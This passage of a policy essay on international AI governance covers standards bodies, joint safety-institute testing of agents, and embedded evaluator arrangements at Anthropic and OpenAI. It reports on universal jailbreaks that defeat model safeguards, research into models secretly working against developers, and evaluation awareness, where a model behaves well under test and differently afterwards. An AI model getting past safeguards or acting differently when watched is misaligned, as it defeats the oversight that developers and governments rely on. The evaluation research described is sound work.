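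This division of tasks fits the questions well. A duty to report is much less useful if only some countries accept it, and no country can see all the outbreaks that threaten it. But detecting an outbreak takes local doctors and laboratories, so surveillance has to be national even though its benefits are global.

Many states did not build their part. By the original deadline of June 2012, only 42 of 193 states said they had the core capacities. In December 2014, during the 2014 to 2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the number was 64 of 196, about a third, according to WHO's *IHR and Ebola* (2015). States reported these figures themselves, and the WHO considered its methods of monitoring capacity inadequate. The treaty had made surveillance compulsory but had not supplied the money, people or political attention it required.

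States also ignored the rules once the epidemic began. More than 40 countries went beyond the measures the WHO's emergency committee recommended. The regulations allow extra measures, but a state that significantly interferes with international traffic has to inform the WHO and justify its measures. Few did so, and the WHO acknowledged that it had little leverage over them.

National capacity was still a weak point in 2026. Club de Madrid's *Global Public Health as a Global Public Good* (2026), written by three health specialists for that year's policy dialogue, says that global commitments "frequently fail to translate into local capacity". The subject was urgent again in May, when the WHO's director-general declared an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda (HIFA, *World Health Assembly, 18–23 May 2026 (5) WHO Director-General's address*, 2026).

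That month's Assembly also had to deal with an unfinished treaty, the Pandemic Agreement. It could not open for signature without an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and the resulting benefits, which states had been negotiating. According to the WHO (2026), they agreed to bring the result to the Assembly of May 2027 or to a special session in 2026. Surveillance depends on such samples, and no single country holds them, so this input does need international agreement, though that need hasn't made agreement easier to reach.

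### Where AI differs from disease

Smallpox could return from any country that still had it. Bangladesh had stopped transmission in 1970, but refugees brought the disease back after the civil war. Eradication therefore required adequate efforts in every country. With frontier AI, strong inspection powers matter most in the few states that host developers. Misuse, however, is more like smallpox because it can happen almost anywhere.

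Evidence about AI is harder to access than evidence about smallpox was. A doctor who suspected smallpox could look for a distinctive rash, and the WHO's scientists could search villages for cases. The evidence about a frontier model is mostly on a company's computers, and trade secrets and national security are reasons to keep outsiders away. Legal compulsion and secret access therefore matter more, and an open invitation like Indonesia's is less likely. No inspector could certify that AI risk is absent in the way the commissions certified that smallpox was, because a dangerous ability may leave no trace until someone uses it.

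AI also changes faster than infectious diseases do. The Assembly called for a revision of the health regulations in 1995 and adopted it in 2005, but it did not take effect for most states until 2007, which was slow even for diseases. A treaty that fixed the details of AI tests would be out of date before it took effect. Treaties are better suited to lasting duties, such as warning other countries of an emergency, and agencies that can revise their methods every few months should handle the tests.

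### Do these questions ignore legitimacy and power?

A critic could accept every answer so far and still object that the questions address who can do a job well, not who has the right to decide how it is done. If a single American or Chinese laboratory could write a testing method that serves everyone, it would be efficient to let it do so. But the laboratory would also choose which dangers to test for, and people in Kenya or Peru might have chosen differently. Health research offers a precedent. Sandler cites a WHO estimate that less than 10 percent of American health research spending addresses the needs of 90 percent of the world's people.

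The problem remains when an international body takes on the task, because those who pay for the body often control it. Sandler presents the International Monetary Fund's practice of tying votes to contributions as a way to attract support. In the preface to the same volume, the Task Force observes that people often question the legitimacy of the Fund's decisions because its voting structure is unbalanced. The arrangement that raises the money therefore also makes poorer members doubt the result. The preface adds that most developing countries lack the capacity to take part in negotiations on global public goods or to carry out what others negotiate. A formal vote does little for a government that can't send an expert to the meeting.

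One response is to treat legitimacy as a separate criterion. Club de Madrid proposes "functional subsidiarity", which assigns each task according to scale, capability, legitimacy and delivery needs. CEPR's *Making Sense of Subsidiarity* (1993) similarly considers accountability as well as efficiency when comparing central and local powers. Lee (2010), in *Global Institutional Choice*, goes further and proposes subsidiarity as a source of legitimacy for a world government, because it would both justify and limit that government's powers. This leaves open who would judge whether states had failed at a task. Powerful states could reject an unwelcome judgement that weak states might have to accept.

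The objection shows that deciding is a separate job from supplying, financing, coordinating and using. One laboratory can supply a testing method while a wider group decides what it should measure. Including more countries in that decision takes time, so it makes sense to insist on it mainly where the result is binding. A country that can ignore a foreign testing method has little need to vote on it. But if the largest markets bar every AI product that fails the test, companies and governments elsewhere have to live with a rule they had no part in making, which gives them a much stronger claim to a say.

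## Which AI safety standards need to be international?

A standard is an agreed way of describing, measuring or doing something. Most AI standards are voluntary, but a government can make one binding by referring to it in a law. People use the word for documents as different as a glossary and a rule against releasing certain models, and countries lose much more by disagreeing about some standards than about others.

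*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) classifies standards by purpose, using categories from Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann: terminology, management processes, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces between systems. The product testing and performance category covers both how to test a model and what result is good enough, which raise different problems between countries. The four layers below separate these two and leave out interfaces, which mostly help systems work together.

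| Layer | Example | What is lost if countries differ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and measures | How to count the computation used in training | Nobody can compare or add up figures from different countries |
| Test procedures | How many tokens a model may use in a hacking exercise | Some comparability and some money, though different tests can find different faults |
| Management processes | Who in a company is responsible for which risks | Mostly money, spent on duplicate paperwork |
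| Limits on acceptable risk | No release of a model that gives expert help with biological weapons | Safety in every country, if the harm crosses borders |

### What differences cost

Suppose two countries both regulate models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and 4 × 10^25 to refine it. A country that counts both stages gets 1.2 × 10^26 and regulates the model, while a country that counts only initial training does not. If the developer publishes both figures, each country can convert the other's number into its own. They can't do this when the underlying details are missing, as they often are for accidents. At a UN Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on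 frontier AI* (2026).

Differences in test procedures do less damage. Two countries that give a model very different token budgets may reach opposite conclusions about it, but they can find out why if each publishes its budget. Countries that all use the same test will also miss the same dangerous models. If a test detects 80 percent of dangerous models, repeating it in a second country detects no more, whereas an equally good test with independent errors would raise the total to 96 percent. Countries therefore need a common way to record how they ran their tests more than they need a single test. At the same UN meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Such standards would also save money for companies like OpenAI, which would otherwise have to satisfy different testers in each market.

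The case for international standards is weakest for management processes. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, a developer must assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the people who hold these responsibilities must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. If Japan divided the responsibilities differently, a company operating in both places might have to keep two organisation charts, but people elsewhere would be hardly any less safe.

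Whether a limit needs to be international depends on how far the harm spreads. Countries can reasonably set different limits for hospital software, because each country's own patients bear most of the consequences. But a catastrophe that starts in the country with the loosest limit can hurt people everywhere. Even then, countries need only agree on a minimum, and any of them can set a stricter limit.

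### Choosing a standard and obeying a limit

Agreeing on a standard is a coordination problem. Suppose two countries must each choose format A or format B for reporting test results. Country 1's companies already use A, and Country 2's already use B. In each cell, the first number is Country 1's gain and the second is Country 2's, in billions of dollars.

| | Country 2 chooses A | Country 2 chooses B |
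|---|---|---|
| Country 1 chooses A | 5, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Country 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |

Once both use A, neither wants to switch alone, because Country 1 would fall from 5 to 0 and Country 2 from 3 to 1. The same is true of B, with the countries reversed. An agreement on either format therefore needs no inspectors or penalties. The difficulty is in reaching it, since each country would like the other to give in. (Game theorists call this game the battle of the sexes.)

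If the countries can't talk, one equilibrium is for each to choose at random, picking its own favourite with probability 5/7. They then match only 41 percent of the time, and each has an expected gain of about 2.1, less than the 3 it would get if both chose the other country's favourite. So a committee where they can talk is useful even if it has no power over them. Country 1 could pay Country 2 $1 billion to accept A, which would leave both with 4, or they could negotiate two standards together and each get its way on one.

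Obeying a costly limit, by contrast, is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Suppose again that one country's effort costs it $4 billion and brings $3 billion to each of the two countries. If both obey the limit, each gains $2 billion. If only one obeys, it loses $1 billion and the other gains $3 billion. This free-rider problem remains even if the countries agree on the full text of the standard. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that people already cite national competitiveness as a reason not to regulate AI, and expect that pressure to grow as AI improves.

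### Who writes the standards

The main international body for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee of a joint committee run by two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to ISO, SC 42 was created in 2017 and has an American secretariat. National delegations have equal votes, and in August 2024 the subcommittee had 39 participating members and 26 observers. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, its work ranges from basic terms to the testing of AI systems. It had published 31 standards by August 2024, and iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a reseller's undated catalogue page, gives the number as 45.

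One of these standards, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its work on AI. It sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, so an organisation can follow it perfectly and still build a dangerous model.

SC 42 is slow. Its members propose each new project and have to reach consensus, and committees typically revise a standard only every five years, though they may start sooner. A standard that SC 42 finished in late 2021 and has not revised since would predate ChatGPT.

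Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write standards to support the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. According to CEN-CENELEC's *artificial intelligence*, their joint committee adopts international standards, including SC 42's, and writes others to fit European law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has the reference published in the EU's Official Journal. After publication, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the corresponding parts of the Act, so companies have a strong reason to follow the standard even though it is formally voluntary.

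In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. The two bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. In response to the second delay, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced emergency measures, under which a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be ready by the end of 2026.

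The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard, with requirements including documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The other standards were still in development in October.

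In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, writing that late standards had helped make compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the drafting of standards more transparent.

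None of this work covers the most capable general-purpose models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for them and instead referred developers to the code of practice. The Commission considers the code comparable to a harmonised standard as a practical tool, but a developer who follows it gets no presumption of conformity. Europe has therefore made the most progress on formal standards for products whose harms are mostly local, and has only the code for the models most likely to cause a global catastrophe.

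### American and Chinese standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a framework for managing AI risks. In 2024 it also published a plan that listed terminology, shared testing practices and incident response as ready for standards, and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs) as needing more research.

NIST's position within the government has since become less certain. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives NIST a consultative role. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has its own agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft,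 xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the two arrangements will be connected.

China works both through the international committees and outside them. It has led the drafting of 78 international AI standards in areas such as data governance and human–computer interaction, according to 南方都市报's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准，涉及数据治理、人机交互等关键领域* (2026). At home, its officials have drafted a standard with specific tests that a generative model must pass before registration. In July 2026, a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity, and 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

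The coordination table helps explain why states put effort into drafting. The country whose format wins gets 5 and the other gets 3, and leading a draft is one way to win. However, a count of standards, such as China's 78, does not measure how much they contribute to safety. A standard for human–computer interaction, for example, may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

### Standards for sale

A standard behind a paywall is a club good, since its publisher can withhold the text from people who do not pay. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, sells a draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. At that price, a set of 45 standards would cost about €6,700. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but the price could deter a student, a small company or a regulator with almost no budget.

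ISO and IEC charge for copies of their standards, which limits who can read them but not who benefits from any safety they help produce. Both organizations depend partly on this income, so if the texts were free, someone else would have to pay for the work. Governments could do so fairly cheaply. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests involving government institutes more as a way around the problem, since they don't depend on royalties.

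### Should government institutes draft frontier standards?

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that the institutes are well suited to this work because they combine technical staff, official status and contacts abroad. It compares three groups in which they could contribute to standards. The smallest consists of the 11 original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI by the United States, the EU and allied governments.

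| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology and interfaces |

The groups could work in parallel, and allied institutes could later submit their drafts to SC 42. But most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff.

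The suggestion for terminology is sensible, because a shared vocabulary is more useful the more countries adopt it. The suggestion for thresholds is less convincing. Allies may well agree on a threshold faster because they have similar values, but that solves only the coordination problem. If the limit binds American developers and not Chinese ones, China can still free-ride. Such a limit would still cover a lot of computing power. Tanner and colleagues report an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. An allied threshold could be a good start, provided that the signatories make China's participation their next task.

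The same paper gives shared interpretability methods as an example of a standard for SC 42's members. These methods seem a poor fit for SC 42, because NIST listed interpretability among the topics that needed more research, and SC 42 is the slowest of the three groups to correct a mistake.

### Certifying states instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an answer to the free-rider problem. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries whose regulation met agreed minimum standards. Each country would still regulate its own companies. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. The proposal is modelled on existing bodies for civil aviation, shipping and financial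 crime.

Suppose the payoffs for a costly limit change so that losing access to a certified country's market costs an uncertified country $2 billion. If Country 1 obeys the limit, Country 2 now obeys too, because it gets 2 by obeying and only 1 by ignoring the limit. However, both countries ignoring the limit is still stable, because then neither closes its market to the other. The ban turns the free-rider problem into an assurance game, in which each country will obey if it trusts the other to do so. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start and let others join, which would make access to the group's market worth having for newcomers.

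Bans also hurt the countries that impose them, so each would prefer to leave enforcement to the others. One option in the proposal is to make enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept buying from an uncertified state would then lose its own certificate, so countries could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

The proposal also suits the division of labour between national and international bodies. Domestic regulators would deal with the companies, so a state could keep its developers' secrets from foreign inspectors. But the certifiers would have to judge a regulator's work without seeing everything the regulator had seen.

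A more serious weakness is that the penalty is probably least credible against the states that matter most. A country that banned all products containing American AI would lose many of the best models and much ordinary software. The United States would lose almost nothing by shutting out a small country, but that country may create hardly any of the danger. The scheme would probably need at least one of the two leading AI powers among its founders, and preferably both.

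### One early standard or several rivals?

The EU's experience supports settling standards early, since companies there faced legal duties before anyone had written the technical detail. Delay also makes coordination harder, because each year that countries use different formats, their companies invest more in those formats and would lose more by switching.

Ho and colleagues, however, warn that rapid progress will make it hard for an international body to keep standards up to date. If every country adopts the same poor test, nobody will be running the better one that would reveal the mistake. Rival standards can also sometimes converge without a treaty. A reader who had worked on energy-efficiency standards gave the example of the American Energy Star programme, which other countries adopted after the United States developed it. The reader was replying to *Supporting global coordination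 in AI development*, a summary of Peter Cihon's 2019 report on AI standards.

A simple model helps to decide between the two. Suppose there are two methods, and nobody knows which is better. If all countries use the better one, they gain 10 a year, and if all use the worse one, they gain *b*. While they use different methods, they gain 5 a year, but after *w* years of trials they know which is better and all adopt it. The methods stay useful for *T* years in total. Choosing one at random now and keeping it gives an average of *T*(10 + *b*)/2, while waiting gives 5*w* + 10(*T* − *w*). Waiting is therefore better if

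$$T > \frac{10w}{10-b}$$

With two-year trials, waiting is better if the worse method is much worse (*b* = 4) and the methods stay useful for more than about 3.3 years. If the worse method is nearly as good (*b* = 9), the methods would have to stay useful for more than 20 years for waiting to be better.

Shared terms are usually like the case with *b* = 9. Either way of counting training computation would do, so countries should pick one soon. Test procedures are more like the case with *b* = 4, which favours trying rival methods first. Fast AI progress makes an early choice more likely to be wrong, but it also leaves less time for a better choice to make up for the wait. If a kind of test is useless after three years, a two-year trial isn't worthwhile even with *b* = 4. The model also assumes that countries publish their results and then give up the losing method, but a country that favours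 that method may refuse to drop it.

Management processes can stay diverse for longer because companies can translate between them. *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, says companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 can use a mapping between their existing system and their duties under the AI Act.

The model does not suit limits on catastrophic risk, since a catastrophe during the trial period could do permanent damage. That is a reason to agree early on a few narrow limits, even crude ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this at the Security Council meeting and gave a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as an example of a limit that every country could support.

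In November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC took more than three years to produce one management standard, so a year is far too short to produce a full set of technical standards in the usual way. It may be long enough to agree on some common definitions and a narrow limit like Amodei's. National agencies could then keep revising the tests that determine whether a model breaks that limit.

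## Which parts of evaluation science need an international supplier?

National agencies that keep revising their tests for dangerous models need good test questions, a model to examine, a way to share what they find, and some common view of what all the findings mean together. These are the four parts of evaluation science, the methods, tools and studies by which people measure the abilities and risks of AI systems. The parts differ in how public they are.

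| Part | Example | How public it is | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and tools | Software for running tests | Public once its maker publishes it | Any capable laboratory |
| Access to models | Examining an unreleased model and its training records | Private, because the developer can refuse | The developer, by contract or under a state's law |
| Results | How long a model's safeguards hold out against attack | Public, club or private, depending on who may see them | Whoever had access |
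| Agreed summaries | The International AI Safety Report | Public, but of little use to a country that distrusts the writers | Experts whom many countries accept |

### Methods and tools

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) offers a free toolkit called Inspect for building and running tests of AI models. In June 2026 it also open-sourced parts of the research software behind its own evaluations. A tester in Nairobi can use this software without asking the institute for permission.

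The best-shot rule applies to writing such a tool, since one good version can serve everyone. Suppose the tool costs $10 million to write and $0.5 million to adapt to another country's languages and laws. If ten countries each wrote their own, they would spend $100 million in total. If Britain wrote it and the other nine adapted it, they would spend $14.5 million. Britain would pay $10 million of that and may eventually decide that this is too much. Other countries would then have a reason to contribute, but they wouldn't need an international laboratory to write the tool.

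Even free software takes expertise to run, and Blomquist and colleagues point out that this expertise is concentrated in a few institutions and regions.

Sharing a toolkit does not make results comparable either. An AI agent, which carries out tasks with some independence, consists of a model and the software around it, called a harness. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Two institutes using the same toolkit with different harnesses could therefore disagree about which model is more dangerous.

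### The network of institutes and its joint tests

Government institutes compare their methods in a network founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. UK AISI (2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

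The new name reflects a narrower purpose. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network has refocused on the science behind evaluation. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain became its coordinator around the time of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego.

Even a scientific network involves some bargaining. NIST (2026), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation hosted the San Diego meeting, wrote that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of the center's efforts and that the center would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. This is the coordination game again, in which every country gains from a common method but would prefer that the method be its own.

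The network ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The February exercise tested whether models that follow safety rules in English also follow them in other languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the exercise's leaders, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as participants.

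The same nine members took part in the July exercise, which tested agents and was the largest so far. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the results were published at a network meeting in Vancouver. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents and cared less about the models' scores.

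Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 software tools in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people who knew each language checked the judgements.

In English, the agents behaved safely in about 40 percent of cases, slightly more often than in other languages overall, but for some models and risks they did worse in English. The highest safe rate in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. In an earlier exercise, where models only held conversations, the best pass rates were around 99 percent. The two exercises used different models and topics, so only part of the difference may be due to the change from conversation to action.

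One judging model disagreed with the human checkers in about 23 percent of cases, and the other in about 28 percent. An error rate of 23 percent can change a score substantially. Suppose people would pass 40 of 100 runs and a judging model gets 23 wrong. Its score could range from 17, if it fails 23 safe runs, to 63, if it passes 23 unsafe ones. In most languages the judges were too lenient because they missed nuances and inconsistencies, so a tester who relied on them would usually think the agents safer than they were.

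The United Kingdom led the cybersecurity part. Testers from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on the same hacking benchmarks and then varied the set-up. One model became less accurate as they raised its temperature, a setting that controls how random its outputs are, while the other hardly changed. Software faults occurred in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the models failed. These faults may have made the two models look weaker than they were, though a more capable model could probably have worked around them.

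Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. The participants warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and AISI did find that models needed at least 30 million tokens to finish a longer hacking exercise. If the network had made 2.5 million tokens a binding standard in 2025, testers who followed it would now be underestimating the best models.

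Of all this work, the language testing had the strongest reason to be international. Kenya and France wrote new tasks, and six countries translated the material and checked the results. A single institute could hire translators, but it would struggle to judge what counts as a convincing fraud in Kiswahili or Telugu. One well-staffed institute could probably have run the cybersecurity tests, but involving three offices helped them agree on a set-up that others could repeat.

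### Access depends on contracts and law

A tester also needs access to the model. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. AISI's methods were as good as before, but it could not use them on that model before release.

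A month later, Anthropic let six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, work inside the company. They have company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are meant to see the unpublished information and tell the public what they conclude.

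The new terms are better for METR than its earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from a company document, and Anthropic could veto their review, although it didn't remove anything. Anthropic now has no veto, but it can still require redactions in agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

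OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls embedded assessors. Their terms differ. Goodfire, for example, studies the inside of models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, while Apollo is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its conditions in detail, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

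| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and records |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in agreed categories | Redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

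Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. A bank cannot normally choose its examiners or tell them which accounts to skip, so the comparison with bank examiners fits where the assessors work better than it fits their powers.

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to its staff. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved.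 OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI narrowed their safety pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) does describe one important protection, Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work.

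A short calculation shows how much access is worth. Let *p* be the chance, before any assessment, that a company has a serious hidden problem, and let *d* be the chance that the assessors find it if it exists. If they raise no false alarms, then:

$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If *p* is 20 percent and assessors find nothing, the chance of a problem falls to about 2 percent when they would have found nine problems in ten, but only to about 15 percent when narrow access meant they would have found three in ten. Readers should therefore give two equally reassuring reports very different weight if the assessors' access differed this much, so they need to know the terms of access.

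An international body would also struggle to get access to AI companies. It could negotiate a contract, as METR did, but the company could refuse to renew it. Only a state can compel a company to give access, either through its own agency or by requiring the company to admit qualified private assessors. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

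Access does matter internationally, because governments elsewhere depend on examinations they can't carry out themselves. A Kenyan official who can't enter a laboratory in San Francisco can still read METR's published findings from there. The official needs those findings, and a reason to trust them, more than access to the laboratory.

### Why some results stay private

National bodies can supply results to the whole world. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents AISI's findings as evidence for decision makers in Britain and abroad. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across the board. Finding one took them minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one. This was an improvement of about 40 times, but the testers could still bypass every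 system they tested.

The time that safeguards withstand attack is useful for governments to know and is not much help to an attacker, while the jailbreaks would be useful to both. A tester can therefore publish how long the safeguards lasted and give the jailbreaks only to the developer, who can repair the weakness.

The two are harder to separate when safety research and capability research overlap. METR's first study under the new arrangement asked how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to prepare for dangerous models. But competitors can also learn from a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it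 aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. The conclusions are therefore a public good, but the evidence behind them remains private. Publishing the conclusions is much better than publishing nothing, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

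Blomquist and colleagues note that governments, too, may keep safety tools private to protect a technological lead. A government that fears helping a rival may still share with allies, as Britain and Australia agreed to do with research findings in May 2026. Findings shared only among allies are a club good.

Published test questions also lose value as their answers leak into training data. Suppose this has happened to a share *L* of the questions. The model gets those right from memory and answers a share *a* of the others correctly:

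$$\text{score} = L + (1-L)\,a$$

If half the answers to a test have leaked and a model can really solve 40 percent of such problems, it scores 70 percent. On a test of dangerous abilities, the leak would make the model look more dangerous than it is. A leak is worse on a test of good behaviour, where it could make an unsafe model look safe.

To guard against leaks, evaluators usually publish their method and some sample questions and keep the rest hidden. A national institute can do this alone, but countries gain from sharing a method. If several institutes use the same method to write separate hidden sets, a leak at one doesn't spoil the others, and each can check whether a surprising score holds up on another institute's questions.

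### Do agreed summaries need wide membership?

Governments can't act on hundreds of separate papers, some of which contradict each other. They need experts to weigh the evidence and explain where it is strong or weak. Two international groups now do this for AI.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to support it. The report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to manage them, but does not recommend policies. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. The second followed in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. AISI, a national institute, provides the secretariat and therefore much of the support for this international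 report.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, after the UN advisory body proposed it. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country. The General Assembly asked the panel for an annual summary report that is relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel's work in 2026 included the estimate of the American and Chinese shares of AI supercomputing.

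Fifteen good scientists from one country could probably write a summary as accurate as either of these, but, as with smallpox, other countries would have less reason to believe it. If American scientists alone concluded that Chinese models were dangerous, officials in Beijing would suspect a commercial or military motive. Blomquist and colleagues also argue for wide membership because shared knowledge becomes more valuable with broader participation. Researchers from countries that mostly use AI can report harms that developers never see.

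If every member can block a sentence, widening the membership makes each finding less likely to be published. Suppose each government has an independent 2 percent chance of objecting to a given finding, and any objection removes it. The chance that the finding stays in is 55 percent with 30 governments and 2 percent with 193. The findings removed would probably be the ones with the most serious consequences for somebody.

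Both groups avoid much of this problem because the UN panel's members do not speak for their governments and the International AI Safety Report's writers have the final say over its text. Nominating experts widely and letting them write independently seems better than a national report or a text that diplomats negotiate line by line.

Which countries take part also matters more than how many. The WHO's smallpox commissions were persuasive partly because they included sceptics. A summary of AI risks needs experts whom the US and Chinese governments would each find hard to dismiss, as well as people from countries with few experts of their own. Even a universal organisation can't guarantee this. The General Assembly appointed the UN panel even though the United States, where several of the leading developers are based, objected.

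Having two groups do similar work is less wasteful than it may look, because they were formed in different ways and a government that distrusts one may listen to the other. A conclusion they reach independently is also more convincing than one reached by a single group. They could save money by sharing the search for evidence, as long as they judge it separately.

### When models recognise the test

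All these suppliers rely on tests, and models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It matters because a model might behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

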